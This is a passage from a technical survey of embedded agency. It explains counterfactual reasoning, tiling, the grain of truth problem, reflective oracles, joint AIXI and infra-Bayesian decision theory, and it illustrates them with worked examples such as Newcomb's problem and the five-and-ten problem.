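Demski says he has not constructed a restrictive theory. He hasn't worked out the constraints, or shown that basic conditional bets can exist in a logical inductor and get both Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge right. He expects the permissive theory to learn well if there are no traps, the agent gets good feedback and the problem isn't Newcomblike, and he hopes the restrictive theory won't need the last condition. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proves neither result. In the comments, he wrote that he should have been more modest in his opening claim that the problem was "mostly settled". Neither theory is updateless, so an agent using either one wouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

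The same gap affects reflective stability. In this literature, a property *tiles* if an agent that has it would build or become only agents that also have it. Demski argues that EDT is stable when payoffs depend only on the actions the agent really takes, which is in effect the no-interference condition. At the start, the agent then values a later action at what it will be worth at the time, multiplied by the probability of getting there. It therefore ranks its later options the same way at the start as when it reaches them, and has no reason to bind itself. The argument covers Newcomb's problem, in which CDT agents do want to bind themselves, but not counterfactual mugging or the demand for $100 million, which violate the condition.

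The closest result for learned counterfactuals is a theorem of Eisenstat's, which shows that a kind of agent tiles. It assumes that the problem isn't Newcomblike and that the agent gets feedback on its counterfactuals, which an agent never gets on its own. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could supply some of this feedback by correcting the expectations that look most wrong. He also suspects that permissive agents will tile badly, since a permissive agent that expected to meet a Newcomblike problem ought to rewrite itself beforehand.

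*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Earlier work on tiling mostly studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem prevents such agents from trusting successors that reason as they do. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he gave no positive result.

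### Keeping promises instead of comparing actions

An agent may not need a value for every action it doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of agents with limited computing power is instead based on a criterion for how an agent treats hypotheses about what to do. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

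In the five-and-ten problem, one such hypothesis is "take the $10 and get $10". The agent tests it by taking the $10, finds that the promise holds, and so can't keep taking the $5. A hypothesis that promised $20 for the same bill would fail its tests. The agent never asks what the other bill would have paid that day, so it has no untaken action to condition on and no bet to refund.

In the repeated Newcomb's problem, this teaches the agent to take one box, provided the predictor foresees the tests as well as the ordinary choices. Taking one box then yields the promised $10, while taking both yields $1 instead of the promised $11. The $11 that had supported the physical hypothesis doesn't affect what the agent learns.

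If the predictor can't foresee the tests, they lead the agent to take both boxes, just as unforeseen exploration does. Testing is also no safer than exploring when an action is irreversible, because the agent must also test any hypothesis that predicts a large reward for pressing the off switch.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies that agents of this kind can converge to when they interact with one another. Folk theorems in game theory typically show that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes, good and bad. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a result may allow lasting cooperation without guaranteeing it.

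## World-models that have room for the agent itself

AIXI can evaluate any action because its hypotheses accept any action as input, but none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Several theories keep AIXI's planning method but change what counts as a hypothesis, so that a hypothesis can describe a world containing the agent.

### What goes wrong without realizability

Bayesian prediction is still useful without *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. Each prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the agent starts with trust p in an expert, its total score never falls more than log(1/p) behind that expert's. For p = 1/1,000, the shortfall is at most about 10 bits, however long the agent predicts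 and whether or not the expert is right.

But doing nearly as well as the best expert is a weak guarantee if all the experts are wrong. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, 90% heads and 90% tails, which it starts out trusting equally. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 9, and each tail divides them by 9, so after three more heads than tails the odds are 729 to 1. Because the lead keeps changing, the agent swings forever between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the dangers of not considering the true hypothesis, along with bad estimates of averages and wrong conclusions about causes. An agent that is wrong about causes will also be wrong about what its actions would change.

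An embedded agent can't meet the assumption just by considering more hypotheses. A fully detailed model of its world would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would need as much room as the whole agent. The agent might still know a short, exact description of its world, such as the laws of physics and the starting state, without being able to work out what follows from it. Ordinary Bayesian uncertainty doesn't include this kind of ignorance, because a Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

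### When the world responds to the model

If the world responds to the agent's model, assuming the model is right can be inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate.

The same situation arises in games, even when no one sets out to spoil a map. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose neither player randomises, and each predicts the other correctly and plays to win. Then the first shows the same side as the second, while the second shows the opposite side to the first. No pair of choices meets both conditions.

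Game theory avoids the contradiction by having both players choose at random with equal probability. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But this solution assumes that each player already knows how the other will behave, which an agent like AIXI would have to learn.

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability to the others' actual strategies and plays the best response to its own beliefs. Beliefs that give the actual strategies positive probability contain a *grain of truth*. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

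Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All but one cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The remaining strategy never defects first. If a player believes its opponent is using one of these strategies, its own best response is also in the set. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may lie outside the set.

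*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 starts to consider player 1's new strategy, player 2's beliefs change, and its best response may change too. Player 1 may not have considered that response, and adding it to player 1's set changes player 1's best response in turn.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

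If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation, and neither finishes. A halting oracle of the kind Slepnev used doesn't solve this, because it can decide halting only for programs that don't use the oracle themselves.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A *reflective oracle* takes a probability p and a program, which may itself call the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

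The random answers prevent paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes. That makes q = 1, a contradiction.
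- If q is above 1/2, then 1 − q is below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no. That makes q = 0, again a contradiction.
- If q is 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

*Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once.

The agent that Leike and colleagues describe uses the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b. It works out their values V(a) and V(b) on a scale from 0 to 1, and considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

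(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action a if the answer is yes. In the five-and-ten problem, if the $10 has a value of 1 and the $5 has a value of 0.5, the probability for the $10 is 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. In matching pennies the values may be equal, in which case the oracle answers randomly and the agent therefore chooses randomly.

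The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce. Such a program can also implement the agent itself, including its averaging over all these hypotheses, so the hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large set of strategies, including all computable ones.

Leike and colleagues also show how to approximate a reflective oracle on an ordinary computer. The method considers the first k questions and allows only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ as the probabilities of answering yes. It runs each program for k steps, rejects sets of answers that already contradict what the programs do, and moves on to k + 1 questions. If it can't extend a set of answers consistently, it goes back and tries another. Every answer eventually settles, but the user never knows when it has.

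### Accurate about the path taken

These hypotheses, like AIXI's, accept any action as input, so the agent can always calculate a value for an action it won't take, but that value may be wrong. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each starts out nearly certain that departing from its usual pattern will earn it nothing forever, so neither tries. The same beliefs can trap AIXI, and an agent can hold them even when its prior contains a grain of truth.

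An agent using *Thompson sampling* acts as though a randomly picked hypothesis were true, and picks a new one from time to time. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game do this, the probability that any given agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1, even if the agents start without knowing the game.

This doesn't cover situations that never arise. Leike and colleagues write that the agents "typically do not learn to predict off-policy", which they consider unavoidable, since an agent can't learn about parts of an unknown environment that it never interacts with. An agent can also meet the standard after falling into a trap, because the standard compares what the agent can expect from then on with the best it could still get. For example, an agent that has switched itself off meets the standard because both amounts are nothing.

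Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct and extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of them, Leike and Taylor, also co-wrote the 2016 paper, which they now say didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct the set of strategies that the solution needs and prove that if the players know the payoffs of a repeated game, they come close to a Nash equilibrium without any forced exploration.

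Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games like matching pennies in which each payoff changes by a tiny random amount. The two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, one would exploit the other, so they never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable set of hypotheses doesn't allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal, because it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never finish. The players therefore randomise only because the oracle helps to create exact ties.

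The players must also share an oracle, and more than one is possible. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes always, never or half the time without contradiction. In a game of chicken, the choice of oracle may determine which driver swerves. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent that only models itself and its surroundings doesn't have this problem.

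The agent's hypotheses here can include an environment that simulates it, but the agent won't necessarily do well in that environment. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, a predictor can run the agent's program, and the agent can learn to expect accurate predictions. But the prediction depends only on the agent's program and the history so far, so the agent holds it fixed when comparing actions, as CDT would, even though its model contains a copy of itself. Taking both boxes therefore pays $1,000 more in the current round. To play its best response, a Thompson sampler that gives little weight to later rounds would have to end up taking both boxes almost every time.

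### Learning to predict oneself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans one step ahead and assumes it will then act as it usually does. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with a reflective oracle, its actual policy can be among those it considers. But Self-AIXI models its policy and its environment separately, so learning how it behaves doesn't help it predict how a copy of it behaves.

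Joint AIXI, which Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, uses a single set of simplicity-weighted programs to predict both its actions and its observations. Each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted both. This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist, because considering an action changes the probabilities it assigns to the worlds it might be in.

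It also means that a hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose to one that predicts actions better. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. Hypothesis A gives each action a probability of 1/2 and, given the action, predicts the reward with certainty. Hypothesis B gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever action the agent takes, and 0.9 to the correct reward. Each round multiplies A's weight by 0.5 and B's by 0.81, so after ten rounds B has gained on A by a factor of about 124. AIXI would have updated the weights on the rewards alone, and A would have gained on B by a factor of about 2.9.

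Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some series of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this copying rule. The probability it gives the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, and the probability it gives the whole series of correct rewards goes to zero. This can't happen to AIXI, because it always gives the copying rule a fixed share of its initial weight.

The theorem is about a series of actions that an adversary chooses and no program can generate. Joint AIXI's actions could form such a series, because its policy isn't computable and none of its hypotheses describes that policy exactly. But Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a series, so they have shown only that its learning can fail.

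They also offer a partial repair, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 at every step. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. With it, the predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. This probably doesn't extend to random environments, though the question is open.

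A different mixture avoids the failure by scoring each hypothesis only on how well it predicts observations, given the actions. The hypotheses may still describe worlds in which actions are evidence about everything else. Wyeth and Hutter remark that this mixture seems to give weight to both CDT and EDT, but scores them by CDT's standards.

### Universes with the agent inside

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues start from agents that do have a grain of truth about themselves. Each agent's hypotheses are *universes*, which assign probabilities to both its actions and its observations. Averaging over universes gives the agent a *self-model*, which predicts its next action, and an *environment model*, which predicts the next observation given that action. In the *embedded best response*, the agent ignores the self-model when choosing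 and takes the actions that are best according to the environment model.

The environment model conditions on the action, as EDT does. Suppose an agent faces the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with $2 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $3 and $0 if only one defects. With probability w, the other player is a twin that always does the same, and otherwise it picks at random. If both kinds of universe give the agent an even chance of each action, then

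cooperating is worth w × 2 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 + w,

defecting is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × 2 = 2 − w,

and the agent cooperates if w is above 1/2. An agent that treated its action as an intervention would always defect.

Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect similar agents under a simplicity prior. Two agents with different 20-bit programs take 40 bits to describe, but if they have the same program, 20 bits and a short instruction to use it twice are enough. If that instruction is 5 bits long, the world with the shared program gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight. They prove more generally that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

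To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every action some probability after every history, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. The condition is easy to meet by including one universe where everything happens at random, but this doesn't make the resulting expectations sensible. If every other universe rules out taking the $10, the expectation for the $10 comes entirely from the random one, however little weight that universe has. The agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it has much the same problem.

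Even with a better set of universes, the agent can still make the error. Suppose an agent has always taken the $5 and considers two universes. In both, it takes either bill with equal probability and the $5 pays $5. The $10 pays $10 in one universe and nothing in the other. Both universes have predicted the agent's history equally well, so their relative weights haven't changed. If the universe where the $10 pays nothing started with more weight, an agent that cares only about the immediate payoff values the $10 at less than $5 and never takes it. An agent that cares about later payoffs might take the $10 to learn what it pays, unless it thought that taking it could be a trap.

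The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, the theorem guarantees that its predictions become accurate, but only for the history it actually generates. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about its universe, including how its behaviour correlates with that of others. The agent that always takes the $5 fits this description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. In the stronger *embedded equilibrium*, each agent responds to the real similarities between the agents, and they approach it only under additional conditions.

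The framework is "coherent" in that agents can predict themselves and one another consistently, and that these predictions come true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents are possible, using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can consistently model universes containing agents that use it. Like reflective oracles, it is an ideal that could not run on a real machine. Demski and Garrabrant list the need for unlimited processing power among the main limitations of reflective-oracle agents, and Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how such agents would treat improvements to themselves.

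Consistent prediction also doesn't guarantee that the agent is reflectively stable. The agent cooperates with its twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as long as its current action is good evidence about the copy or predictor. But it updates on everything it observes, so it refuses to pay in a single counterfactual mugging, even though it would have committed to paying before the coin toss.

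### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The other theories are attempts to make the agent's hypotheses rich enough to contain the whole truth. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of posts starting in 2020, a hypothesis doesn't have to contain the whole truth. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and is true if the real distribution is in the set. "The reward copies the action" can therefore be a complete hypothesis even though it doesn't predict the actions, whereas joint AIXI needs a program that predicts both actions and rewards.

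The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. Suppose one bet pays $4 for certain and another pays $10 if a ball is red, and the probability of red is between 30% and 60%. The second bet's expected payoff is only $3 in the worst case, so the agent takes the first. A Bayesian who settled on 45% would value the second bet at $4.50 and take it.

Worst-case reasoning can also represent a predictor. For Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment for each possible prediction. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the environment gives the agent an unlimited reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. This never happens in reality, but including it ensures that a false prediction is never the worst case.

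| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without the unlimited rewards, the worst case would be an empty box whichever policy the agent chose, so it would take both boxes.

The same method works when a predictor responds to what the agent would do in another world. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, there is a 50% chance that the coin lands tails and the agent contradicts the prediction by paying. That would earn an unlimited reward, so the policy's expected value is also unlimited. The worst case for paying is therefore $4,950, compared with nothing for refusing. In the earlier example of a fine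 in another world, the agent likewise chooses L, because it has a 1% chance of being in the exploring world and contradicting a false prediction. The agent keeps to such choices later because the theory's update rule retains the value of outcomes that an observation rules out. In this respect the theory resembles UDT.

This works only if the agent has some chance of reaching the situation that the prediction is about. If that chance is zero, the agent can never contradict the prediction, so a false prediction can again be the worst case. The method also represents predictions of the agent's policy, so it doesn't directly cover environments that respond to how the agent learns.

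Untaken actions also have values, but these can be very pessimistic. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that the $5 pays $5 and the $10 pays something between nothing and $10. It values the $10 at nothing and takes the $5 forever. This isn't a mistake by the theory's standard, because the hypothesis is true and guarantees no more than $5. An agent that also considers the hypothesis that the $10 always pays $10 has to take the $10 at some point to learn whether it does.

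Learning theory for such agents accordingly measures regret against what the best policy is guaranteed to earn under a true hypothesis, rather than what it would have earned in hindsight. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper bounds on this regret for an algorithm called IUCB, along with lower bounds, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this work. Bandit problems consist of separate rounds, so results about them don't show how to learn safely when an action can ruin every later round. A regret bound can also hold for an algorithm that takes far too long to run, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines this problem.
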